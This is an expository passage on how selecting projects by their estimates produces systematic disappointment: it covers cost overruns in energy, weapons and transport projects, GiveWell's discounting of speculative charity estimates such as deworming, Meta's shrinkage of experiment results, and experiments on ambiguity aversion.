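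In an earlier phase of the research, Merrow and his colleagues examined ten energy projects, only four of which had led to a finished plant. The estimates for all ten had to be revised sharply upward, even after allowing for inflation. Selection at the final approval can't explain why the estimates for the six unbuilt plants were also too low. Earlier screening might explain it, because the ten projects may have attracted serious attention only after their first estimates came out low. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the original estimates for energy plants were too low in general.

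Merrow and colleagues warn that conventional estimates will routinely overstate the advantages of advanced technology over its competitors, which is close to the over-selection claim. They don't conclude that companies should avoid innovation. An innovative plant may cost far more than estimated and still be much cheaper than the technology it replaces, and even a plant that performs badly may teach the company how to build profitable ones.

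### Weapons and technical advance

RAND had found a similar pattern in weapons two decades earlier. Marshall and Meckling (1962), in *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*, compared early and late estimates of the production cost of 22 aircraft and missiles. On average, the latest estimate was 6.5 times the earliest, and for one missile it was 57.6 times the earliest.

Much of this increase came from inflation and from smaller orders, which raise unit costs. Two analysts, working separately, adjusted for both and arrived at average factors of 3.2 and 2.4. Technical experts then classified each system by the size of the advance its designers were attempting.

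| Technical advance | Systems | Average factor, first analyst | Average factor, second analyst | Lowest and highest factors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.0 |
| Medium | 6 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.6 to 2.8 |
| Large | 10 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 0.8 to 14.7 |

Averaging the ratios of actual to estimated cost can make noisy estimates look biased. If two weapons each cost 100 and their estimates were 50 and 150, the estimates were right on average, but the ratios are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33. The median ratio is less sensitive to this problem. For systems with large advances, it was 4.2 on one analyst's figures and 3.4 on the other's, compared with about 1.5 for systems with small advances. Averaging therefore can't account for most of the difference between the two groups.

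The factors for ambitious systems also varied more. Four of the ten hardly exceeded their early estimates, while the other six had factors of at least 2.7. Three of the four that stayed close to their estimates had unusually late first estimates, made when engineers already knew more. These results fit the selection account, in which larger errors produce larger overruns, but they fit equally well with the view that new technology brings unforeseen expenses.

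Marshall and Meckling attribute most of the error to design changes, which they think mattered much more than mistakes in pricing a fixed design. A guidance system expected to weigh a few hundred pounds might end up weighing a ton. The military might also ask for changes after learning something new about enemy defences. Contractors often defended their estimates by saying they had priced a different weapon. Marshall and Meckling still count the resulting cost increases as errors, because the officials who approved a weapon had treated the estimate as the price of a given level of performance.

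They also say that contractors had a strong incentive to understate costs. A low estimate helped them win approval, and the usual contract covered any costs above it. The armed services wanted approval from Congress, so they had little reason to object. Contractors faced heavier penalties for missing performance targets than cost targets, and performance fell only slightly short, which supports this explanation. But engineers who hit an unexpected problem would also have spent more money to meet the performance target, so honest mistakes could produce the same pattern.

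Selection can also hide overruns. After adjustment, cargo and tanker aircraft cost on average only 1.2 times their estimates, partly because their technology was familiar. Marshall and Meckling also suggest that, because the military could buy commercial aircraft instead, it developed only those cargo aircraft whose costs remained roughly competitive. Projects with the worst estimates may therefore be missing from the record. If buyers can cancel projects as costs rise, estimates for the finished projects may look more accurate than estimates for all the proposed projects were.

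Harman (1971), in *Acquisition Cost Experience and Predictability*, compared weapons from the 1950s and 1960s and found that estimates were less accurate for those with greater technical advance and longer development. This relationship showed essentially no net change between the two decades. A broader review, Merrow, Chapel and Worthing's *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies* (1979), found that new technology, poor definition and later changes were the main factors in estimation errors across all the types of system it examined.

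Marshall and Meckling remark that large errors were to be expected in a period of rapid technical change. The fact that so much of the error was in the same direction still needed explaining, and Quirk and Terasawa's selection model is one explanation.

### Distinguishing selection from optimism

The selection and optimism accounts have different implications for projects that nobody built. If selection is the only cause of overruns, cost estimates are unbiased over all candidates, and those for rejected projects are too high on average. If everyone is optimistic, even the estimates for rejected projects are too low, unless large random errors outweigh the optimism. Deliberate understatement and unforeseen technical problems also make estimates too low before any selection takes place.

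Two imaginary firms whose projects all cost 100 can have the same overruns for different reasons. The first firm's estimates are unbiased with an error spread of 40, and it approves only projects estimated below 100. The second firm estimates every project at 68 and approves them all. The approved estimates average 68 at both firms, so the overrun is 47 percent.

Now suppose both firms respond by adding 47 percent to all future estimates. The optimistic firm's estimates rise from 68 to 100, and its overruns disappear. The firm with unbiased estimates now approves only projects whose original estimate was below 68, about 21 percent of them. After the increase, the approved estimates average about 67, so the projects still overrun by 50 percent. Adding the same percentage to every estimate can't undo the selection, because the firm still approves the projects whose costs it underestimated most.

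The increase does help the firm with unbiased estimates if the firm applies it after choosing projects. The approved projects will cost 47 percent more than estimated on average, so a finance department that adds 47 percent to their estimates will budget the right amount. But the same increase is too large for projects that have not yet gone through selection.

Real projects probably involve both causes. Private companies paid for the plants in RAND's study, so they had less reason than defence contractors to deceive themselves or anyone else. They also distrusted estimates from people trying to sell them a process, and usually redid those estimates before seriously screening projects. Overruns persisted despite these checks, so deliberate understatement probably doesn't explain all of them, though honest optimism or ignorance could.

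### Flyvbjerg's case for behavioral bias

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, has argued for many years that the main cause of cost overruns is human bias, both deliberate and unintentional. In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) reject random error, scope changes and technical complexity as explanations. Their data include a well-known sample of 258 transport projects, later extended. They acknowledge that such samples are unrepresentative because they include only projects with reliable records, but they believe that overruns in the wider population are probably larger.

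Flyvbjerg and colleagues measure overruns from the budget at the time of the formal decision to build. Critics prefer the later budget in the construction contract, which usually gives smaller overruns. The earlier budget is the right one for judging whether decision-makers were well informed. It is also the budget most exposed to selection, because decision-makers use it to choose which projects to approve. Flyvbjerg and colleagues note that the real decision often comes before the formal one, and that overruns measured from the real decision are typically much larger still.

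Flyvbjerg argues that honest errors should be spread fairly evenly around zero, so overruns and underruns should roughly balance. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Optimism bias in project appraisal*, showed that this doesn't follow, because selection alone can make the approved projects disappoint on average. This can happen even when politics and other considerations affect the decision, provided that the estimate has some influence.

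One simulation tested how large the effect could be, using 461 road and rail projects proposed for Sweden's transport plan for 2010 to 2021. It treated the listed costs and benefits as true, added random errors to produce the estimates, and selected the 100 projects with the highest ratio of estimated benefits to estimated costs. The selected projects cost about 15 percent more than estimated when the error spread was 30 percent, and about 30 percent more when it was 50 percent. Their benefits were overestimated by similar amounts.

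When the program approved only a tenth of a larger pool, with an error spread of 40 percent, costs were almost 40 percent above the estimates. Average overruns in 21 published studies ranged from zero to 50 percent. Selection could therefore produce overruns as large as those in the studies if real errors are as large as the simulated ones and competition is as strong. But the error spreads were assumed and were the same for every project, so the simulation gives no evidence about first-of-a-kind projects in particular.

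Some studies have found that cost-benefit ratios have little influence on which transport projects go ahead, which would weaken the selection effect. Eliasson and Fosgerau reply that money is scarce, so estimated cost nearly always affects the choice, even when the ratio doesn't. They add that most ideas fail before anyone publishes an estimate, and that even a project that seems to have no competitors has usually survived earlier screening.

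Their results also count against demanding a higher ratio of benefits to costs before approval, a natural response to overruns. A stricter requirement increases the average disappointment, although it also raises the average value of approved projects. In the simulation, approved projects remained much better than random ones even when the errors were large. This is evidence against Flyvbjerg's conclusion that cost-benefit analysis based on such poor forecasts would be strongly misleading.

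Eliasson and Fosgerau propose a test that requires records only of finished projects. If selection contributes to overestimation and the errors are independent of the final result, the overestimate should be smallest for the projects that turn out best. A project with a mediocre result needed an estimate that was too high to win approval, while an excellent one did not. But good luck after approval would create the same pattern, because it improves a project's result and makes its estimate look less inflated, even if the estimate was exactly right at the time.

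They say they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion. Promoters may well misrepresent costs, but overruns don't prove that they do.

### Separating the causes in California

In *What causes post-decision disappointment?*, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) tried to measure how much each cause contributes, using 5,610 highway contracts that California awarded between 2000 and 2014. The state received up to 33 bids per contract and usually chose the lowest. The winning bids totaled $24.88 billion, and the state eventually paid $27.65 billion, an overrun of 11 percent.

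Only one bidder competed for 131 of the contracts, so the state could not have selected the bid with the most favourable error. The overruns on these contracts implied that bids were about 2.7 percent too low in general. Applied to all the contracts, this bias accounts for $0.67 billion of the overrun. A statistical model that also used the losing bids attributed another $1.85 billion to selection and left $0.25 billion unexplained.

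| Cause | Share of overrun | 95 percent interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General bias | 24% | 0 to 45% |
| Selection | 67% | 49 to 82% |
| Unexplained | 9% | 3 to 20% |

The split depends on contractors bidding the same way whether or not they have competitors. Contractors in competition may deliberately bid low on items they expect the state to need less of, then recover the money on others. If competition made bids another 3 percent too low, general bias would account for about half of the overrun instead of a quarter. Contractors also choose what price to bid, so a bid may differ from an honest estimate of what the state will pay.

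The study shows that selection can be a major cause of recorded overruns, and that researchers can estimate its size when they have the losing bids and some contracts with no competition. It doesn't show that selection would cause two-thirds of the overrun on a new type of reactor, because road-building is familiar work and the study concerns only the choice of a contractor for a road the state had already decided to build.

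Vilkkumaa and Liesiö also simulated what happens when researchers have data only on the chosen options. In one simulation, general bias caused 44 percent of the disappointment, but a standard regression on the chosen options gave a figure of 100 percent. Their method, which also used the estimates for rejected options, gave 49 percent. In another simulation with six types of option, the type with unbiased but noisy estimates appeared to have the third-largest bias. Estimates for first-of-a-kind projects could therefore look more optimistic than they are simply because they are less precise.

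Correcting estimates for their average bias but not for noise can make choices worse. In one example, the true values of ten options have a spread of 4, and their estimates are 2 too high but otherwise accurate to within about 1. The true values of ten other options have a spread of only 1, and their estimates are 0.1 too high on average, with an error spread of 10. Removing the average bias lowers the accurate estimates by 2 and the noisy ones by only 0.1. The noisy options are then chosen more often, and the average true value of the chosen option falls by about 0.4.

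A government that cut each department's estimates by that department's average optimism could still favour the projects it understands least, because the correction would penalise a consistently optimistic department more than one whose estimates were little better than guesses.

### Projects that seem unique

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024), in *Uniqueness Bias*, studied whether projects that managers considered unique were more likely to go over budget. They interviewed the leaders of 219 finished IT projects from 34 organisations and asked how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others, on a scale from 1 (not unique at all) to 10 (truly one of a kind).

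Among the 167 projects with cost data, each extra point on the scale was associated with an additional cost overrun of about 5 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 1 to 9. The fitted line implies that projects rated 1 came in about 6 percent under budget on average, while those rated 10 overran by about 38 percent. The estimated chance of an overrun of at least 76 percent rose from 1 percent at the bottom of the scale to 37 percent at the top. Ratings had no significant relationship with delays or benefits, although fewer projects had data on these.

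The researchers then checked whether the projects were unusual, and found similar earlier projects in the same organisation or industry for all 59 that managers had rated 7 or higher for uniqueness. Most of the projects rated 9 or 10 were replacements of complex old computer systems. One manager at a logistics company rated a warehouse project as completely unique because it was the first to use a particular program in the Czech Republic, although the company already ran that program at nearly 1,000 other sites.

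Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that people who think their project is unique fail to learn from other projects and so underestimate its risks. They illustrate this with a textbook that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman planned with several colleagues. The group expected to finish in about two years. One member then recalled that similar groups had taken at least seven years and that about 40 percent had never finished. The group kept to its plan and its optimistic forecast anyway, and the book took eight more years. Selection among many candidate projects therefore seems an unlikely explanation for the underestimate.

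Selection could also explain the IT results. Managers gave higher uniqueness ratings to projects with many design unknowns and shifting requirements, both of which would make estimates less accurate. If the organisations had approved projects partly because they looked cheap, the projects rated more unique would have overrun more even without any optimism. An estimate can be poorly informed even when people elsewhere have done the same work many times, as when the Czech manager couldn't find any local developers who had used the software.

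The researchers found that none of these characteristics helped predict extreme overruns once they accounted for perceived uniqueness, which counts against this reading. But perceived uniqueness may be a better measure of how little the team knew.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. Managers rated their projects after finishing them, and a manager whose budget had doubled might have decided that the project was unlike any other. The researchers acknowledge that their statistics can't rule this out, but they consider it less likely because the ratings also correlated with technical features of the projects. Ratings collected before the work began would help settle the question.

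Managers who rated their project as more unique were also more likely to agree that nobody would have built it if they had known its real cost. This is close to the definition of over-selection, but the correlation was weak, rests on managers' opinions after the event, and is compatible with any of the explanations for why the original estimates were too low.

People may also underestimate how uncertain an unfamiliar project is. Flyvbjerg recalls a Swedish official who had to decide how much money nuclear companies should set aside for dismantling their reactors. No country had yet dismantled a whole fleet of reactors as planned work, and storing the waste would take centuries. Yet consultants had estimated a lower risk of cost overruns than Flyvbjerg's data showed for ordinary roads and railways. The official rejected their report and used the transport figures as a minimum. A correction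 based on the consultants' figure would have adjusted the reactor estimate less than an estimate for a road.

### Estimates for rejected projects

Flyvbjerg recommends basing forecasts on the results of similar finished projects, a method called reference class forecasting. This can correct a budget whatever caused past overruns, if the new project was selected in a similar way. Eliasson and Fosgerau agree that the method can also improve the choice of projects if different classes get different corrections. But overruns on built projects include the effect of selection, so they overstate the bias in the original pool of proposals.

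Measuring that bias directly would require knowing what the rejected projects would have cost. A rejected project that goes ahead later has usually changed, or someone has found a reason to rate it more highly.

A cheaper test would be to have a second team estimate the costs of both approved and rejected projects without seeing the original figures. In the example with an error spread of 40, the approved estimates average 68 and the rejected ones average 132. If the second team's errors are unbiased and independent, its estimates will average about 100 for both groups, which would show that selection had caused the gap between the original averages. If the original estimates were all about 30 percent too low and contained little noise, an unbiased second team's estimates would be higher than the originals for both groups.

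The test, like rescoring molecules, can't catch an error that both estimates share. This is a particular problem for a new technology, because both teams may be unaware, for example, that a raw material will clog the reactor.

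## Practice in charity evaluation: well-tested and speculative programmes

Companies seldom publish the reasoning behind their project estimates, but some charity evaluators do. The best-documented case is GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities and directs donors' money to them. Its staff and critics have argued in public since at least 2011 about how much to trust high estimates.

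### Estimating the good done per dollar

An evaluator usually works out how many people a programme reaches for a given sum, multiplies by the benefit to each person, and adjusts for whatever the calculation leaves out. Suppose that $1 million buys mosquito nets for 100,000 young children, that 4 in 1,000 of them would otherwise die of malaria, and that nets prevent a quarter of those deaths. The programme saves 100 lives per million dollars. These figures are invented, but real estimates for nets have strong support. Chris Smith, a former GiveWell analyst, cites randomised trials, national malaria trends and evidence for each step from insecticide to fewer bites as evidence that nets work. An estimate for nets might be off by a third, but probably not by a factor of ten.

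Now suppose a campaign for a new safety law also costs $1 million, has an estimated 1 percent chance of success, and would save 10,000 lives if it succeeded. Its estimated value is also 100 lives. But nobody has run hundreds of similar campaigns and counted the successes. If the real chance is 0.1 percent, the campaign is worth 10 lives, and if it is 10 percent, it is worth 1,000.

Deworming falls somewhere between the well-tested and the speculative programmes. The pills are cheap and kill intestinal worms, but GiveWell's main reason for funding them is that treated children may earn more as adults. The evidence for this comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single trial in Kenya.

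### Karnofsky's restaurant

A new restaurant has three Yelp reviews averaging 5 stars, and an older one has 200 averaging 4.75. Ranking by the average puts the new restaurant first, although the older one is probably the safer choice. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, used this example in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He was arguing against donors who multiply several rough guesses together and give to whichever charity scores highest. He wrote that such a donor might let a child drown rather than ruin a $1,000 suit, based on a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives.

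As a better method, Karnofsky described how the website BeerAdvocate ranked beers:

rating = (v × R + m × C) / (v + m)

Here v is the number of reviews, R is their average, and C is the average for all beers, which was 3.66 at the time. The site set m at 10, which is like giving every beer ten average reviews to start with. With the same values of m and C, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

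This is shrinkage in another form. The weight on a beer's own reviews is v/(v + m), which equals the shrinkage weight if m is the variance of individual reviews divided by the variance of the beers' true quality. Karnofsky thought it was unclear how to justify an m of 10 instead of 1 or 100. The choice hardly matters in his restaurant example, because the older restaurant ranks higher for any m above about 0.7. But he recalled that BeerAdvocate's rankings changed dramatically when it lowered m, with lesser-known beers overtaking the popular ones.

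Karnofsky applied the same idea to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm an enormous number of people if refused. Suppose the values of ordinary actions average zero with a spread of 1, and someone claims an action is worth X, where the spread of the error in the claim is also X. The corrected value is X/(X² + 1), which is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10, and about 0.01 for a claim of 100. Above X = 1, a bigger claim makes the action less attractive. If we instead assumed a 99.99 percent chance that the claim is worthless, the action's expected value would still grow with X.

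The result depends on assuming a normal distribution. In a comment on the post, the philosopher Toby Ord, of the donors' group Giving What We Can, agreed that rough estimates need correcting but said the normal distribution was the wrong one for such cases. He added that some health programmes nearly pay for themselves, so their benefit per dollar can be almost unlimited.

Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much the estimated cost of saving a life through a typical charity depends on the assumed spread of true values. He started from a published estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed the charity was in the top 5 percent of its field. A typical charity then saves a life for about $260 if the middle 95 percent of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10, and for about $4,500 if they differ by a factor of 10,000. Barry thought an assumption like this explained why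 Giving What We Can recommended charities that GiveWell did not.

Karnofsky didn't want evaluators to rely on the formula. He thought a prior he could write down would omit most of what he knew, so he preferred to state his intuition openly and let others challenge it. He gave more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of evidence supported. He also distrusted donors who multiplied an optimistic estimate by 10 or 20 percent, because the size of the cut might not reflect how weak the evidence was.

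### Whether a guessed prior is better than none

Eight years later, Smith argued that evaluators rarely have the records of past results needed for a Bayesian correction, because most charitable programmes have never had a rigorous evaluation. For new causes, nobody has had a chance to collect such data. Smith calls the correction a "wrong-way reduction", meaning that it replaces a hard problem with a tidy solution that requires something nobody has.

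Smith illustrates this with his own estimate of the chance that anyone will emulate a whole human brain on a computer in his lifetime. He first thinks of 1 in 10,000, then of 1 in 100, and compromises on 1 in 1,000. That estimate can go into the same calculation as the odds of a coin toss, even though he could easily have chosen a number ten times larger. He also thinks Karnofsky's position is inconsistent, because anyone who can describe a prior can do the calculation, so an intuition that can't be used in a calculation is probably not a prior.

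Defenders of Bayesian methods replied that they already distinguish robust probabilities from fragile ones. Someone might give a 50 percent chance of heads to both a coin that landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses and a bent coin that nobody has tossed. Three heads in a row would barely change the estimate for the first coin but would raise the estimate for the bent coin to 80 percent, if every bias was equally plausible at the start. Smith accepted that robustness was the right thing to look at but doubted that anyone could reliably measure it in the cases he had in mind.

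They also replied that an imperfect correction is better than none, because every method of choosing starts from some unproven assumption. This is often true. In titotal's simulated charity evaluation, a proper correction raises the number of lives saved from about 89 to 157. An evaluator who thinks the spread of errors for speculative programmes is 100 when it is really 200 still saves roughly 120, which recovers almost half the loss.

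But a wrong prior can also do harm. Suppose the speculative programmes' true values are twice as spread out as those of the well-tested ones, but the evaluator assumes the spreads are equal. The correction then leads the evaluator to choose mostly well-tested programmes and save about 190 lives, compared with about 250 for someone who used the raw estimates. So whether a guess helps depends on whether it is roughly right about both the true values and the errors, and Smith has good reason to doubt that it will be for new causes.

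Rather than offer his own formula, Smith suggests evaluating a programme with several models, surveying experts, and funding work whose results will soon be visible. Nets do much better than deworming when evaluated with several models.

### How GiveWell arrived at 0.13

Researchers surveyed the children in the Kenyan trial about 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment. Deworming appeared to raise income by about 11 percent, averaged over the three surveys. Smith advises caution because worm infections in the trial were much heavier than in most places today, the randomisation was unconventional, and none of the measured health gains could easily explain such a large effect on income.

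GiveWell multiplies the measured effect by 0.13, which it calls a replicability adjustment. This is the share of the effect it would expect a perfect repeat of the trial to find under the same conditions. Cohen explains in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay* that GiveWell expected an effect of about 1 percent before considering the trial. The trial raised that expectation to about 1.4 percent, which is 13 percent of the measured effect.

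The 0.13 is a ratio of two effects, not the shrinkage weight. The weight is only about 0.04, because going from 1 percent to 1.4 percent covers about 4 percent of the distance between the prior and the trial result. In the normal model, a weight that small means the error spread is nearly five times the spread of true effects. Most of the 1.4 percent comes from the prior. If GiveWell had started from a prior of zero, the same weight would have given an effect of about 0.4 percent and an income benefit less than a third as large.

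A 2018 staff paper, *Deworming replicability adjustment (JS)*, shows how an analyst can build such a prior from other evidence. It considers three ways deworming might raise income: through weight gain, better cognition or more schooling. For cognition, studies of deworming and test scores suggested an effect on income between −3.5 and 3.7 percent. The trial's income result at the time was about 14 percent, with a range of 4.5 to 23. The trial's range is about 2.6 times as wide as the range for cognition, so the trial gets a weight of about 1/(1 + 2.6²), or one-eighth. That gives an effect of about 2 percent, roughly one-seventh of what the trial measured.

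The same reasoning gave a factor of 4 percent for weight gain and 16 percent for schooling. The paper used 16 percent because only one of the three routes has to be real. It acknowledged that this figure was not adjusted for the quality of the studies, treated the three routes as independent, and relied on links to income that the analyst had not reviewed in depth.

GiveWell's later figure of 13 percent draws on an analysis of mechanisms like this one, an informal Bayesian calculation and a qualitative judgement. In 2023, Cohen kept it but cut the estimated benefit by another 10 percent, because the effect might fade with age. For this adjustment, he also calculated a separate factor for each survey. He multiplied measured effects of about 23, 19 and 7 percent by factors of 7, 8 and 19 percent, which gave 1.6, 1.5 and 1.3 percent. The evidence is so noisy that a threefold difference in the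 measured effect hardly changes the adjusted estimate. The main factor doesn't seem to have changed since, as titotal still gave it as 13 percent in 2026.

GiveWell applies another large discount because children in today's programmes have fewer worms than those in the trial, which coincided with an El Niño. This discount varies between deworming programmes, but the factor of 0.13 is the same for all of them, so it affects only how deworming compares with other kinds of programme.

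Even after these cuts, GiveWell's *Evidence Action's Deworm the World* (2024) estimates that deworming does 11 to 15 times as much good per dollar in Nigeria as giving poor people cash, and 10 times as much in one Pakistani province. If nearly all the benefit is future income, leaving out the 0.13 adjustment would raise these figures to between about 75 and 115.

GiveWell nevertheless removed deworming from its list of top charities. According to Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs*, GiveWell still considered the programmes highly cost-effective but thought their impact too uncertain for the list. It now plans to reduce its spending on deworming over time, because the grants take a lot of staff time and it isn't confident they are cost-effective. A separate requirement for strong evidence is a form of pessimism, since it can exclude a programme with a higher corrected estimate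 than one on the list.

GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) reviewed past deworming grants in India and concluded, with caveats, that GiveWell would make them again. The review used updated figures for how many children had received treatment, which can show whether the programme delivered its pills but not whether the children will earn more as adults. GiveWell's record is therefore very weak evidence about whether funding deworming was the right choice, though it is a good guide to how an evaluator handles a doubtful estimate.

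### Adjusting the inputs or the total

In 2022, GiveWell offered prizes for criticism of its methods. *GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions* (2023) names Noah Haber's "GiveWell's Uncertainty Problem" as one of the two winners. Another entry put a range on every number in GiveWell's model. One of its authors later suggested in *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* that GiveWell could use such ranges to penalise less certain estimates.

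GiveWell declined to add a separate correction for selection. *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* says that GiveWell already deals with most of the problem by adjusting important inputs sceptically, as it did with the deworming trial. GiveWell admits that it has not always done this and promises to be more consistent. Later, answering a forum question titled *Does GiveWell still plan to model the uncertainty of their...*, it agreed to publish a range for each final estimate but said it would not base decisions on that range.

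In principle, correcting the inputs can be enough. If a programme's value is the product of several independent quantities, its expected value is the product of their expected values, so an evaluator who corrects every input properly has also corrected the total. Reducing the total again for uncertainty would then be a mistake, and titotal warns that adding a full correction on top of the 0.13 would correct for the trial's good luck twice.

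A speculative programme is likely to have more inputs that nobody has corrected, and the errors in those inputs remain in the total. titotal objects that GiveWell seems to examine each programme in isolation and then treats the results as equally reliable. Even when programmes get equal scrutiny, one estimate can be far more uncertain than another, and the more uncertain one would still have an advantage.

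The simulated charities show how this could happen. If scrutiny halved every error spread, from 50 to 25 for the well-tested programmes and from 200 to 100 for the speculative ones, the leading speculative programme would still have a higher estimate than the leading well-tested one (about 245 lives compared with 179) but a lower true value (about 123 compared with 168). titotal isn't certain that GiveWell's estimates have this problem. That depends on how much error remains after the adjustments, which outsiders can't easily measure.

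titotal thinks that limiting the top-charities list to programmes with many randomised trials avoids most of the problem, because programmes on it should have more similar error spreads. titotal also considers GiveWell the most careful group in effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and found hardly any discussion of the curse by others. Groups that compare more speculative causes probably need the correction more.

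### Priors learned from past experiments

A company that tests changes to its website has much of the information that Smith says charities lack. It may run thousands of similar experiments, and it can calculate the sampling error in each. It can then subtract the variance of those errors from the variance of past results to get the variance of the true effects, so its prior comes from data instead of intuition.

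Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested this approach at Meta. The simplest version, global shrinkage, uses one prior for every experiment. Their hybrid version widens the prior when a result is large. If the true effects and the errors both have a spread of 1, global shrinkage halves every result, while the hybrid method reduces a result of 1 to 0.33, 2 to 1.1, and 10 to 9.6.

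Karnofsky does the opposite with the mugger, whose claims he treats as less credible the larger they are. Both approaches can be reasonable. Meta knows how large its sampling errors are, so a result ten times that size is almost certainly real. The error in the mugger's claim has no such limit, and Karnofsky assumes that it grows with the claim.

The researchers studied 167 experiments that Meta had repeated with the same change and new participants. They used the first result to predict the second and measured the average error in percentage points of the business metric.

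| Method | Average error | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First result at face value | 0.128 | – |
| Global shrinkage | 0.112 | 12% |
| Hybrid shrinkage | 0.101 | 21% |

The repeat experiments contain sampling error too, so even a perfect estimate of the true effect would not have predicted their results exactly. The improvement in estimating true effects may therefore be larger than the table shows. But Meta's researchers were testing their own method, and they measured the accuracy of estimates, not whether the company would have chosen better changes.

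Global shrinkage pulled the estimates for the most successful experiments too far towards zero. In simulations where very large effects were more common than the prior implied, it could do worse than making no correction. A charity evaluator who guesses a prior faces the same danger, but Meta can discover the mistake by repeating experiments.

GiveWell has tried something similar on a small scale. To judge whether the benefits of deworming fade, Cohen looked for studies of other childhood programmes that had measured adult income at least twice. He found ten, of which three suggested a declining effect, two a growing one and five a mixed pattern. He therefore kept assuming, with low confidence, that the effect is constant. Ten studies of programmes as different as childcare and health treatment are a poor substitute for thousands of tests on one website. Even Meta's prior would help little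 with a product unlike anything the company had tested.

### The case for speculative giving

Defenders of speculative giving can accept all of this and still fund untried programmes. Programmes may differ much more in true value in areas that other donors neglect, because nobody has yet taken the best opportunities there. Ord's point about programmes that nearly pay for themselves also suggests that a few options could be far better than the rest. A prior drawn from ordinary charities would then discount the best speculative ones too heavily.

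Funders can also pay for information, as GiveWell did when it helped fund the 20-year survey in Kenya. Deworming's estimated effect on people's consumption was a gain of about 30 percent in an earlier, smaller sample, but about 9 percent in the new survey. Adding the new data lowered the estimated average effect on income from about 14 percent to 11. A survey that corrects an estimate this much can be worth its cost even if the programme proves less effective than expected, because it improves later grants.

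Some funders also accept that most of their grants will fail. Smith cites the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker, as an example of this high-risk, high-reward strategy. Suppose each speculative grant has a 1 in 20 chance of saving 5,000 lives and otherwise saves none. The average is 250 lives per grant, more than the 155 saved by the leading well-tested programme in the simulation. A funder who makes 20 such grants has a 36 percent chance of no success, but with 60 grants the chance falls to about 5 percent.

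A larger portfolio reduces the role of luck, but it can't correct an error that all the estimates share. If the real success rate is 1 in 100, the grants save 50 lives each on average, however many the funder makes. The funder may eventually notice the error, since 60 failures in a row would be unlikely at a rate of 1 in 20 but not at 1 in 100. But the funder first has to see whether the grants succeeded, and many speculative programmes aim at effects that nobody will be able to measure for decades.

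## Experiments on human choice: unknown odds and unfamiliar options

Charity evaluators write their estimates down, so others can check how much they discount speculative programmes. But most people choose between familiar and unfamiliar options without calculating anything. In experiments, many avoid the option whose odds they don't know. Economists disagree about whether this caution is a sensible response to error.

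### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns that each contain 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The other holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. A player names a colour, draws one ball from either urn and wins $100 if the colour matches. Many people prefer the urn with known odds, whichever colour they name. Economists call uncertainty with unknown probabilities "ambiguity", and they call this preference ambiguity aversion.

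The preference conflicts with expected-utility theory, in which a person gives every event a probability and picks the option with the highest average utility. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red must think the chance of red in the other urn is below 50 percent. If they also prefer the known urn when betting on black, they must think the chance of black in the other urn is below 50 percent too, but the two chances have to add up to 100 percent.

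Ellsberg's other example uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which implies that they think red is more likely. But many of them would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Yellow wins in both bets, so this choice implies that they think black is more likely than red. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, describe such behaviour as ubiquitous in the real world and note that it violates the classic models of choice under uncertainty.

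Theorists have responded by loosening those models. In one version, a person can give red and black a probability of 0.4 each and leave the remaining 0.2 unassigned. In another, the person considers every composition of the urn that seems possible and judges each bet by the composition that is worst for that bet. In the worst case, a bet on black has no chance of winning, while a bet on red still has a one-third chance. A bet on "black or yellow" always has a two-thirds chance, but a bet on "red or yellow" might have only a one-third chance. This pessimistic rule reproduces both of the usual choices, but it doesn't explain why anyone would want to follow it.

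### Biased perception as a correction

One possible reason is that people's judgements are noisy. In *Perceiving Prospects Properly*, Steiner and Stewart (2016) study an agent that perceives prospects with random error. Even if these perceptions are right on average, the agent overvalues whatever it chooses, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

In Steiner and Stewart's model, the perception that leads to the best choices exaggerates small probabilities and understates large ones. Psychologists had already found this pattern in people's choices and made it part of prospect theory, a description of how people treat gains, losses and risks. The pattern resembles shrinkage. For example, someone who moves each perceived probability a fifth of the way toward one half would treat a 5 percent chance as 14 percent and a 95 percent chance as 86 percent.

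In an earlier working paper with the same title, Steiner and Stewart (2014) also derived status quo bias (a preference for leaving things as they are) and a tendency to value outcomes relative to a reference point. The summary of the published article mentions only the result about probabilities, so the published model is weaker support than the working paper for the idea that avoiding unfamiliar options corrects for noise.

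### A rule for marking down unfamiliar options

*Cautiousness* (Compte and Postlewaite, 2012), a paper marked preliminary, addresses unfamiliar options more directly. An agent chooses between an option that is easy to evaluate and one that is hard to evaluate. A naive agent takes the option with the higher estimate, while a cautious agent takes the hard-to-evaluate option only if its estimate is higher by some margin.

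Compte and Postlewaite doubt that real people could calculate the correct amount of shrinkage. Suppose several people guess how many coins are in a jar. The standard model implies that people with less time to look rely more on their shared prior, so their answers move closer together as their information gets worse. Compte and Postlewaite call this convergence an unfortunate artifact of assuming that everyone knows the average number of coins in such jars and the typical size of their own errors. They assume instead that people know, perhaps from experience, only which of a few simple rules works best in the kind of situation they face.

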